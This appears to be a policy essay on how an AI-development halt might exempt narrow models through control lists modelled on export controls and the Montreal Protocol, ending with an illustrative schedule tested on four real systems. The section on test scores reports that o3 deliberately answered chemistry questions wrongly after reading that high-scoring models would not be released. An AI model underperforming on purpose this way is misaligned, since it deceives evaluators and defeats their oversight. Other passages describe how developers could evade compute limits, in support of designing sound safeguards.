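1. The danger follows a property that someone can measure.
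2. Officials can check that property, either on the item itself or during its production.
3. Nobody can cheaply turn an approved item into a dangerous one.
4. Governments can revise the list faster than the technology changes.

Steel comes closest to meeting all four premises. Nuclear reactors and chemicals fall short on some, and the regimes that govern them have added other rules to compensate. Failing one premise therefore doesn't rule out a list for AI, but drafters would need to compensate for it as well.

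### Does the danger follow a measurable property?

A control list can use the strength of steel, because strength determines how fast a centrifuge rotor can spin before it bursts. A reactor's heat output and running time give a good estimate of how much plutonium it has made. Chemicals are harder to control by measurement alone. A laboratory can measure how toxic phosgene is, but industry uses it in bulk, so controls under the Chemical Weapons Convention also depend on purpose and quantity.

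Larger training runs have generally produced more capable AI models, but the relationship is loose. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, calls the idea that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". Developers can also improve results by letting a finished model work longer on each question, connecting it to tools, or compressing its abilities into a smaller model. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts.

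A halt can use a FLOP limit even if FLOP doesn't rank models correctly, as long as nobody can train a dangerous model below that limit. Letting models think for longer means the limit has to be lower, but doesn't make it impossible to set one.

General ability has no agreed unit. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) shows that officials would get unreliable results from counting a system's uses. If "social media" counts as a use, a language model looks very general, but so does a simple encryption routine, which even more products rely on. If the use is "predicting the next token", the same model looks narrow. Defining generality by revenue would make BlackRock's trading software more general than a chatbot. The paper leans towards counting the commands that a program accepts from other software, but admits this is not fully rigorous. On a simple count, a chatbot might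 look narrow because it does everything through one text box.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, object to measuring models at all. Regulators favor compute and model size because they are easy to measure, but can learn little from them about particular harms, such as biased hiring or insecure code. Wang and colleagues would rather regulate uses, which is sensible for those harms but doesn't suit a halt, because its supporters think a superintelligent system would be dangerous whatever its intended use.

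### Can officials check it?

Any competent laboratory can measure a steel sample's strength by pulling it until it breaks. Inspectors can count a reactor's fuel and sample a chemical plant's tanks if they know where to go. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) recount in *Governing dual-use technologies* that an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. The treaty that the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme violated had no inspectors, so the programme came to light through defectors.

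A finished AI model does not reliably show how much computation went into it. An official who has the weights can count them, but needs the developer's records to know how long training lasted. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), none of the jurisdictions it examined has an independent technical way to verify the figures developers report. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that some companies may not track the exact figure.

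Officials could do better under a halt, because they could estimate a run's size in two ways and compare the results. One way is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time. The other uses the model's design and the amount of data, as entry 4E091 did. If a developer declared 10^22 FLOP but rented enough chips for fifty times that, inspectors would have reason to ask what the extra chips were for.

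The MIRI draft would let the Technical Body request checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training) and pause a run that showed worrying abilities. This resembles taking samples from a chemical plant while it operates. But inspectors would also see code and data that are valuable secrets. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States rejected a proposed verification method for the biological treaty partly over concerns about exposing such secrets.

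### Can someone convert an approved model?

Turning a weak steel tube into a strong one usually requires melting it down and starting again. Some steels, such as maraging steel, can be strengthened by baking alone, so the control-list entry also covers them while they are still soft. Making plutonium suited to weapons in a power reactor requires replacing the fuel much sooner than normal, which inspectors can notice. Chemicals are easier to convert, because a precursor may be only a reaction or two away from a weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore also lists precursors and limits quantities.

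How much work it takes to convert an AI model depends largely on what the model has already learned. In early 2025, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere took Qwen2.5-32B, a general language model that Alibaba had released, and trained it further on 1,000 worked answers from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. The model solved 8 of 30 problems from a mathematics competition before the training and 15 afterwards, or 17 when the researchers also made it work longer on each problem.

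Even at full speed, those chips could perform only about 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP in that time, about 1/400 of the amount at which MIRI's draft requires a report. The draft also lets people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites, so someone could do all of this legally and unseen. The EU also has a rule on further training. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company that modifies a general model takes on the duties of a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Qwen2.5-32B, a third would be tens of thousands of times more than the researchers used. The Commission wanted to spare small companies paperwork, so drafters of a halt should not borrow its figure.

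#### Learning from another model's outputs

Those 1,000 answers came from a stronger model. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation. DeepSeek used it on a larger scale in January 2025, when it trained several small models on about 800,000 answers from its R1 model. One of them, with roughly a hundredth of R1's parameters, solved 55 per cent of the problems in the same competition, against 80 per cent for R1. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* concludes that distillation separates a model's abilities from the size of its original training run.

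Further training can improve a model a good deal, but it doesn't make every model as capable as the best one. The small models were already general before DeepSeek trained them further, and competition mathematics is easy to practise and mark. In August 2025, before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. That version still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged below its high-risk level.

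A model trained on only one kind of data is harder to convert into a general one. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in February 2025, was trained to predict DNA sequences. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data, and it performed poorly on them. Other researchers reported later that year that modest further training restored part of the missing ability, so conversion within a field can take little computation. Teaching Evo 2 to write English would require most of a language model's training, because DNA contains no English. For a model like GPT-3, that training took about three times as much computation as MIRI's draft allows for post-training, although better methods would now reduce the amount needed.

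Unlike Evo 2, many products described as narrow are built from general models. Google made MedGemma, a set of medical models released in May 2025, by training its general Gemma 3 models further on medical material. Wang and colleagues would still class such models as general, because further training customises the underlying abilities without removing them. The obvious way to build a cheap medical model today therefore produces one that does not satisfy the premise about conversion.

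#### Splitting one training run into several

A developer might also stay under a limit by dividing the work. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes runs that one organisation coordinates across several sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, from runs in which many contributors supply computers without a central coordinator, such as INTELLECT-1. A run of the second kind may have no one to apply for an exemption.

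Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that a determined developer could exceed every proposed training limit by using sites that are each too small to need registration. By the same estimate, a run of 10^25 FLOP over ordinary internet connections would cost roughly three times as much as normal. The estimates come from a model that extrapolates from much smaller experiments. The largest published run using this kind of method, Covenant-72B, took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below MIRI's limit.

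Developers can also train the parts of a system separately. *Decentralized Diffusion Models* (2025) divided images into groups, trained a separate image generator on each group, and added a small program to choose between the generators. With the same total computation, the combined system outperformed a single model trained on all the images. The researchers had no limit to evade, and the result may not carry over to large language models. But a rule that counted each generator separately would have recorded several small training runs instead of one large one.

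Drafters therefore have to decide which training compute to add together. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) finds that the EU's AI Act probably counts further training towards its limit, whereas Biden's executive order left this unclear. Article IV of MIRI's draft sets its limits for each run. Read literally, it would allow a series of further runs just under 10^23 FLOP each, though every run above 10^22 FLOP would need approval from inspectors, who could refuse.

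### Can the list keep up?

The strength threshold for steel can stay the same for decades because the physics of spinning tubes doesn't change. Reactor designs also change slowly. New toxic molecules appear faster than the schedules are updated, but the general purpose criterion covers them in the meantime.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* criticises the EU for using a fixed threshold while the computation behind frontier models has doubled about every six months, growing 350-million-fold in 13 years. A halt would stop that growth, and might also slow the rate at which the computation needed for a given ability falls each year. Rahman, after corresponding with the drafters of MIRI's agreement, assumes that software would improve by only 50 per cent a year under it. At that rate, the computation needed would fall by about half during a list change as slow as the Novichok one, instead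 of by a factor of six. Existing procedures might then be just about fast enough.

That assumption depends on the research restrictions working. Averages also hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of normal progress. A list can allow for such a discovery only by leaving a wide margin from the start.

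Governments may also disagree about where the line should start. In its 2025 consultation, the European Commission proposed 10^22 FLOP as the threshold for a general-purpose model, then settled on 10^23 about three months later (Orrick, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models*, 2025). The technology had hardly changed, but the Commission raised the threshold tenfold because it had removed some of its original reference models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that these were research projects by universities and non-profits, and that the Commission no longer considered them representative.

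### Six candidate parameters

The table applies these tests to the properties that drafters might plausibly use.

| Parameter | Known before training? | Checkable on the finished model? | Effect of cheap conversion | Effect of technical progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, as a budget | No, needs records | Figure barely moves while ability rises | Same figure buys more ability |
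| Parameter count | Yes | Yes | Figure stays the same while ability rises | Small models improve |
| Kind of training data | Yes, if inspectors see all of it | Hardly | New data can change the result | Slow |
| Form of output | Yes, from the design | Yes | Easy to change if the model already knows language | Slow |
| Scores on general tasks | No | Yes, if the model shows its full ability | Scores rise quickly | Tests become too easy |
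| Ability to act through tools | Partly | Yes, with the same condition | Others can add tools without any training | Fast |

Training compute separates specialized models from general ones well in many ordinary cases. Microsoft pretrained Aurora, a weather model published in 2025, on 32 A100 chips for about two and a half weeks, which is at most 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The general model gpt-oss-120b, from the same year, took about 5 × 10^24, over 300 times as much. But Evo 2, a DNA model, took roughly 2.2 × 10^24 by the usual formula, while Covenant-72B, a general model, took 4.8 × 10^23. MIRI's limit of 10^24 would forbid Evo 2 and let inspectors approve Covenant-72B. These cases fit Ansari's view that compute works as an initial screen but not as a whole system of rules.

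**Parameter count** also puts Aurora, with 1.3 billion, far below gpt-oss-120b, with about 117 billion. But it fails for Evo 2, which handles only DNA yet has 40 billion parameters, far more than the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that can hold a conversation. The Commission chose not to set a separate parameter threshold because training compute already reflects both the number of parameters and the amount of data, though it calls compute an "imperfect proxy". For an exemption, a parameter count would mainly be useful for checking the developer's other figures, since anyone who has the weights can verify it.

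**The kind of training data** explains much better why Evo 2 is narrow. It learned only from DNA, whereas Covenant-72B learned from general text. The training method would not be enough to identify narrow models, because Evo 2 learned by self-supervision (predicting missing parts of its own data), which Wang and colleagues associate with general models. A data test can fail if it covers only the latest training. An official who checked only MedGemma's medical data would have missed the general text that Gemma 3, the model it was built on, had already learned from. The test needs the training data for every model in the product's ancestry, including any whose answers were used for training.

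**The form of output** puts Evo 2 outside the EU's definition of a general-purpose model, although its training compute is over twenty times the threshold. The Commission singles out language for a persuasive reason. Models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other kind of output gives them such a range of abilities. But the test fails on Gemini Robotics, which Google DeepMind announced in March 2025. The model outputs movement commands for a robot, but Google built it on Gemini 2.0, a general language model. An exemption for any model that outputs only steering and braking commands could likewise let a general model through.

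*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that most legal definitions already describe what a model produces, and few capture its generality. "Generative AI" was the defined term in 27 definitions, and "general-purpose AI" in only eight. Singapore's framework is based on output alone, so it covers a small text generator but would miss a general system that generated no content. The Commission avoids some of these errors by allowing exceptions in both directions, but it must then judge unusual cases individually.

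**Scores on general tasks** come closest to measuring what a halt is meant to limit. A general knowledge test would identify Covenant-72B as general despite its modest compute, whereas Evo 2 couldn't read the questions. The Commission says it may consider such tests in future. But a model must exist before it can be tested, and its score can be misleadingly low. In experiments that OpenAI and Apollo Research published in September 2025, o3 sometimes gave wrong answers on a chemistry test after reading that high-scoring models would not be released. Its written reasoning showed that the mistakes were deliberate, a problem that doesn't arise when testing the strength of a steel bar. Wang and colleagues also point out that evaluators can test a task-specific system against a clear target but have no such target for a general one. It is much easier to show that a tumour detector finds tumours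 than to show that it can do nothing else.

**The ability to act through tools** distinguishes Aurora, which returns forecasts, from the ChatGPT agent that OpenAI released in July 2025, which can operate a web browser and edit files. Drafters would have to specify general-purpose tools, since a driverless car also acts on the world. The larger difficulty is that the ability often depends on software outside the model. Tool calls are usually text that another program reads and carries out, so anyone with a capable language model can add them. DeepSeek's interface for R1 did not support calls to other software when the model came out in January 2025, so an official who tested it then would have classed a leading general model as unable to act through tools. DeepSeek added that support in a May update.

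### The case for imperfect proxies

A defender of control lists could accept all these failures and still want a list. No threshold has ever matched danger exactly. Weak tubes can go into slower centrifuges, and makers have designed chips to fall just under the limits, but the lists still forced buyers to accept worse goods, pay more or take risks that intelligence agencies could spot. On this view, a list of exempt AI only has to make evasion expensive and likely to attract attention.

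This reply works for large training runs from scratch. Rahman's estimates suggest that dividing a run of 10^25 FLOP among small sites would take about $31 million of hardware. That method wastes computation, so the developer needs more chips, and each extra chip is one more that officials might find missing when they check a registry. Rahman thinks that tracking chips, limiting their memory at unregistered sites and rewarding whistleblowers would together make such projects detectable again. The reply also works for a model like Evo 2, because turning it into a general model would require a second large training run, which officials have a reasonable chance of noticing.

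Exempting a model for its purpose fails when the model was built from a general one. Twenty-six minutes of training on 16 chips is neither costly nor visible, and one engineer could probably do it alone, which leaves little for a whistleblower to see. If a halt exempted products like MedGemma because they were medical, officials would be relying on the owner not to do that training.

A control list can also delay a centrifuge programme for years even if some shipments get through, because the programme needs thousands of rotors. An AI developer needs to succeed only once and can then copy the model. Scher and colleagues make a similar point when they compare their draft with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most people credit the treaty with limiting the number of nuclear states, even though several countries built weapons outside it or after leaving it, but Scher and colleagues think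 that even one superintelligence would be too many.

Conversion of exempt models matters less while exempt runs stay smaller than the ones behind published models. Developers have already published the weights of many general models, and MIRI's draft accepts that people will go on using them, so someone who wants a general model for a forbidden purpose could start from one of those. But MIRI's carve-outs could authorise runs above 10^24 FLOP without naming a maximum. If a developer used a carve-out to train a model at 10^26 FLOP on general text and medical records, the result could be more capable than any model available to download, and its owner could convert it as cheaply as the researchers converted Qwen.

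## What would a list of exempt AI look like?

A list of exempt AI needs a default rule for the systems it leaves out, and governments have three options. They could forbid all training above some size and list the exceptions. They could allow training by default and list what is forbidden, as export control does for goods. Or they could forbid a purpose and use lists mainly to decide who must report, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

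### Three default rules

| Arrangement | Who pays if the rule stops a harmless system | Who pays if a dangerous system gets through | A new kind of system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban with a list of exempt systems | Its developer and the people it would have helped | Everyone, though the system has to pass as an exempt one | Forbidden until governments add an entry |
| Freedom with a list of banned systems | The few developers whose systems resemble a banned one | Everyone | Allowed until governments notice it and agree on an entry |
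| Ban on a purpose, backed by lists | Developers whose stated purpose officials disbelieve | Everyone | Legal or illegal at once, depending on its purpose, but officials may not hear of it |

Reasoning models, a recent example of a new kind of system, work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. These models improved mainly through a new form of training done after the first training run. Scher and colleagues see OpenAI's series as an early sign that progress may come to depend less on huge training runs. A list of banned systems based only on the first training run would have missed this change. A list of exempt systems would have blocked any large run for such a model, since no entry would cover a general language model. Under a purpose rule, officials would have had to decide whether OpenAI was trying to build superintelligence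 or a better tool for tasks such as maths tutoring.

The purpose rule also suits AI less well than chemical weapons. Nobody makes sarin by accident, so banning its production for forbidden purposes covers nearly every case that matters. But Scher and colleagues think a developer could create superintelligence accidentally, because nobody knows where the point of no return lies. Their Article I therefore forbids activities that "materially advance toward ASI", whatever the developer intends.

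The choice between the first two arrangements depends on how the two errors compare. Let p be the chance that a new kind of system is dangerous, H the harm if somebody trains a dangerous one, and D the loss from delaying a harmless one. The expected loss is pH if the system is allowed by default and (1 − p)D if it is forbidden, so forbidding is better when H/D is greater than (1 − p)/p. If one new kind in a thousand is dangerous, the harm has to be more than 999 times the loss from a delay. Much of the argument over default rules is about the size of H. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone will think the harm easily exceeds that threshold, while someone who expects a bad but recoverable accident may not.

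A government that accepts the case for a halt has already taken a view on H, so it should forbid large training runs by default and list the exceptions. It can still allow small runs by default and keep a purpose rule as a catch-all.

### Exemptions in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has combined a ban with listed exceptions for decades. It phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Developed countries had to stop making CFCs for ordinary uses by the start of 1996, but asthma inhalers still relied on CFCs to propel the medicine, and for most patients no substitute was ready.

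The members had agreed on a test for such cases in 1992. A use counts as essential only if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society, and if there is no technically and economically feasible alternative. Even then, a country may make new CFCs only if users have taken all economically feasible steps to cut use and emissions, and existing or recycled stocks can't meet the need.

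Each exemption specifies a country, a use, a number of tonnes and a year. A government nominates the use, a panel of technical experts reviews the request, and the members decide at their annual meeting. The government later reports how much it used. In an emergency between meetings, the treaty's secretariat can approve up to 20 tonnes after consulting the panel.

Laboratories have a standing exemption and need no nomination. The exemption sets a minimum purity, 99.5 per cent for most of the chemicals, and limits suppliers to containers and cylinders smaller than three litres or glass ampoules of 10 millilitres or less. Filling refrigerators from ampoules would be impractical, so the packaging limits largely serve as a test of purpose. The members have also narrowed the exemption, removing three uses from 2002, including a test for oil in water.

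The country exemptions shrank too. Russia's allowance of a CFC solvent for its space industry fell from 100 tonnes for 2012 to 75 tonnes for 2015. Ending an exemption sometimes hurt people. At the end of 2011, Americans lost Primatene Mist, an asthma inhaler sold without a prescription, and regulators didn't approve a version without CFCs until November 2018.

The condition about existing stocks of CFCs is the most useful one to copy. For AI, it would mean asking whether a model that already exists, perhaps with some further training, could do the job. If so, the developer doesn't need a new large run. The comparison is limited because the damage from CFCs exempted for inhalers depends on how much is used, whereas one dangerous model could be enough to cause the harm the halt is meant to prevent.

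### An illustrative schedule

The illustrative schedule below combines the Montreal conditions with devices from the control lists. No government or institute has proposed it, and its numbers are rough choices that officials would have to test. An applicant must meet every condition in a column.

| Part | Entry 1: biological molecules | Entry 2: physical forecasting and driving |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Predicting or designing proteins, DNA and RNA | (a) Forecasting weather, air quality and oceans, or (b) driving road vehicles |
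| Compute, including every earlier model it builds on | At most 3 × 10^24 FLOP | At most 2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Data | Molecular sequences and structures, and labels from a closed list | (a) Instrument readings and physics simulations; (b) vehicle sensor recordings, maps and drivers' control inputs |
| Ordinary text anywhere in the data | At most 100 million tokens | At most 100 million tokens |
| Output | Sequences, structures and labels from the same list | (a) Numbers for places and times; (b) steering, braking and acceleration commands, or a path for the next ten seconds |
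| Excluded features | Writing free text or program code; calling outside software; building on a general model; data on viruses that infect people, animals or plants | The first three |
| Yearly quantity | 6 × 10^24 FLOP per developer, 3 × 10^25 worldwide | 4 × 10^24 FLOP per developer, 2 × 10^25 worldwide |
| Facility | One declared site, open to inspectors throughout the run | The same |
| Purpose | Research, medicine, farming or industry, where no existing model would do | Public forecasting or civil transport, where no existing model would do |
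| Expiry | Permit after two years; entry after three unless governments renew it | The same |

The compute limits are set with cheating in mind. A developer that falsely claimed an exemption under Entry 1 could train a general model with only about as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can already download.

The worldwide total serves the same purpose as the one-tonne ceiling for Schedule 1 chemicals. If one organisation secretly diverted the whole year's allowance under Entry 1 to a single run, that run would use 3 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than outside estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

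The text allowance is an absolute amount, not a percentage. It is about 1/3,000 of GPT-3's training data, which leaves room for stray captions and file headers.

The ban on virus data in Entry 1 is meant to prevent misuse. It doesn't cover viruses that attack bacteria, because scientists want to design those as medicines.

The expiry dates fit within the term Finke recommends for a whole agreement, which is five years unless the parties extend it by two. Finke also rates fixed time limits low for accuracy, because the passing of a date is no evidence that the risk has changed. Renewal should therefore depend on a new review of each entry.

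### Four systems

The table compares four real systems with the closest entry for each. All four have an honest civilian purpose, so they would all have passed a test of stated purpose alone.

| | ESM3 | Aurora | EMMA | BioMedLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of model | Protein | Weather | Driving | Medical text |
| Entry | 1 | 2(a) | 2(b) | 1 |
| Compute | Passes | Passes | Unknown | Passes |
| Data | Passes if keywords count as labels | Passes | Fails | Fails |
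| Output | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Excluded features | Doubtful | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Result | Exempt if its data leave out the listed viruses | Exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt |

#### ESM3

At about 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, ESM3 is just over MIRI's limit and needs an exemption. An official would go through Entry 1 in this order:

1. **Domain.** ESM3 predicts and designs proteins, so it qualifies.
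2. **Compute.** The figure is about a third of the limit. Inspectors could check it against the design. Biohub's *ESM3* gives the model 98 billion parameters, and EvolutionaryScale gives the training data as 771 billion tokens. By the usual formula, one pass through those data takes 6 × 98 billion × 771 billion, or about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The declared total therefore implies about 2.4 passes, which the training code should confirm.
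3. **Earlier models.** Biohub says the developers added hundreds of millions of synthetic data points, including protein structures that software had predicted. The entry counts the compute behind that software too. It would change little, because Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, finds that the largest protein language models use about ten times the training compute of specialised models such as AlphaFold.
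4. **Data.** The data cover 2.78 billion natural proteins, but also keywords for what each protein does. If those keywords counted as ordinary text, ESM3 could exceed the allowance of 100 million tokens. Under the entry they count as labels, provided that the developer hands over the complete list before training.
5. **Output.** The model produces sequences, structures and function keywords, all of which the entry allows. An official might hesitate over Biohub's statement that ESM3 "reasoned in a chain-of-thought" to design a fluorescent protein. In a chatbot, that phrase means reasoning in words. Here it means generating a protein in stages.
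6. **Excluded features.** EvolutionaryScale removed sequences from viruses when it trained the small version that it released to the public. If the large version learned from the full data, it fails, and the company would have to train it again without them.

Evo 2 took about twice the compute to train, but it would pass this last step more easily because its developers left the viruses listed in the entry out of its training data.

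If the entry exempted "narrow" models, it would be unclear whether ESM3 and Evo 2 qualified. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* puts both in a "general-purpose" category with the leading language models. That makes sense in a database of biology software, where the other models each do one biological task. In a halt, the same category would deny a protein model an exemption it should have, so the entry defines its domain without the words "narrow" or "general-purpose".

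#### Aurora

Microsoft's weather model passes every step, and the main doubt is whether it needs an exemption. Its first training run took at most 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which assumes the chips ran at full speed throughout. Chips rarely do, and at half speed the total would be 7.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which is under MIRI's reporting threshold. A developer that wanted certainty would report the run anyway.

Microsoft calls Aurora a foundation model for the Earth system and trained it further to forecast air pollution, ocean waves and the tracks of tropical cyclones. Someone could argue that this makes it general. Entry 2(a) covers weather, air quality and oceans together, which avoids this argument.

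Much of Aurora's data came from physics simulations on supercomputers. If the entry counted those simulations as "earlier models", a weather developer might have to add up the computation used in decades of government forecasting. The count should include only software whose parameters came from training. Under that rule, Aurora would use less than one per cent of the Entry 2 limit, which leaves room for a successor trained with a hundred times as much computation.

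#### EMMA

In 2024, Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, published EMMA, a research model that plans a car's path from camera images. Waymo built it by further training a small version of Google's Gemini, a general language model, and it writes the path as text, though its task makes it look like a good example of narrow AI.

EMMA therefore fails on data and on excluded features, and nobody outside Google can work out its compute, because Google hasn't published the compute used for Gemini. Limiting EMMA's output to numbers wouldn't help, since Gemini's knowledge would still be in the weights.

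This result is awkward because the approach extends beyond research. Waymo has said that its cars' AI includes a component it trained using Gemini. A driving model that learned only from road footage would pass, but it would lack the general knowledge that helps a car interpret, say, a handwritten detour sign.

The company could still legally keep adapting an old version of Gemini without an exemption, as long as it stayed within MIRI's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP.

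#### BioMedLM

Stanford researchers released BioMedLM in 2022, a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained only on medical abstracts and papers. Training took nearly nine passes over about 35 billion tokens and used about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, so under MIRI's draft anyone could train the model without permission.

Whether a hospital group could train a much larger version matters more, and the list would not exempt it. Its free-text output would be enough to disqualify it. Its data would also fail, because medical papers are ordinary text and BioMedLM's collection was already about 350 times the allowance. Its domain would be doubtful, since medical papers often discuss proteins. A large model that learned to read and write from medical papers would also learn statistics, argument and a great deal about the world.

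Meditron shows how a percentage test would have gone wrong, because the result depends on which training data is counted. Researchers at the Swiss university EPFL made it in 2023 by training Meta's general model, Llama 2, on about 47 billion tokens, almost all of them medical. Meditron is a medical model if only that stage counts, but medical text is about two per cent of the total if the two trillion tokens used to train Llama 2 are included. The medical stage took roughly 2 × 10^22 FLOP, so inspectors could approve the same work under the post-training rule. Hospitals could no longer train large new language models, but they could keep adapting existing ones.

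### Objections to the schedule

Scientists could fairly complain that the schedule would freeze useful research. Biohub reports that ESM3 solved harder design problems as its developers made it larger, and that the biggest version is ten times the size of its predecessor. Entry 1 would cap compute at three times what ESM3 used. It would also forbid combining a protein model with a language model, so biologists couldn't question the protein model in English.

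Some valuable work would still be allowed. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* reports that researchers used a further-trained version of the model to design a working virus that attacks bacteria. Such viruses might one day treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) says the model was trained on nine trillion DNA base pairs, and a run of that size would fit inside the limit. Governments could also copy the Montreal emergency allowance and let the Technical Body approve a small amount of extra compute between meetings, for example during an epidemic. But any list strict enough to stop much else would delay some good science, and supporters of a halt have to accept that openly.

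States will also bargain for their own industries, and under the Montreal Protocol this led to large exemptions. Besides its exemption for essential uses, the treaty has a separate one for methyl bromide, a gas that farmers used for sterilising soil. Its test is easier to meet, because a government can argue that losing the gas would cause "significant market disruption". For 2005, when the ban began in developed countries, the United States obtained an exemption for 9,553 tonnes, about 37 per cent of what it had used in 1991. Strawberry growers were among the main beneficiaries. The American allowance fell to 235 tonnes for 2016, the last year of its exemptions, so annual review eventually worked.

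Drafters of an AI list should avoid any test based on market disruption, since every company in the field could meet it. The schedule's worldwide totals also help, because each permit for a Chinese carmaker would leave less for an American one, giving someone a reason to object. But the United States and China, the only founding members of the Executive Council in MIRI's proposal, could agree to raise the totals together. Other countries might also suspect them of using what they learned from inspections for their own benefit, since the proposal by Scher and colleagues would give both governments information about declared runs. In the version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the authority keeps that information to itself unless a run breaks the treaty, which would be fairer to exempt companies elsewhere.

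Declared purposes can be false, a problem the Montreal Protocol has also faced. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, although governments reported almost no production. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China. Training runs leave no such trace in the air, so inspectors would have to detect false declarations by examining the data.

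A developer could disguise English text as protein data by writing it in the 20 letters that stand for amino acids. If 300 billion of ESM3's 771 billion training tokens were disguised text, as much as GPT-3 was trained on, they would make up 39 per cent of the data, and the chance that ten random samples all missed them would be 0.61^10, or about 0.7 per cent. If only 0.1 per cent were disguised, inspectors would need about 4,600 samples to be 99 per cent sure of drawing one, but 771 million tokens wouldn't teach a model very much. Recognising a disguised sample would be harder. Many of the real proteins come from unknown microbes in soil and seawater, so inspectors couldn't look each one up, and they would have to test whether it looked like something a living cell could make.

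Evaders can also learn from an entry exactly what to imitate, just as Nvidia learned from the published chip thresholds what to build. How much this matters depends on the condition. A company can fake a medical purpose by changing how it describes its model in public. To meet the data and output conditions in full, it would have to train a model only on protein data and have it output only proteins, which is the kind of model the entry is meant to allow. Governments can publish the conditions but keep the details of the checks secret, including which files inspectors will sample and which tests they will run on the half-trained model.

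A company could use a genuine protein run to keep a team skilled at large-scale training and to test methods that would later work on language. ESM3, a protein model, is a transformer, and Biohub says it improved with feedback methods similar to those developers use on chatbots. MIRI's whitelist of permitted techniques would limit such practice, but it would also stop biologists from inventing better ones.
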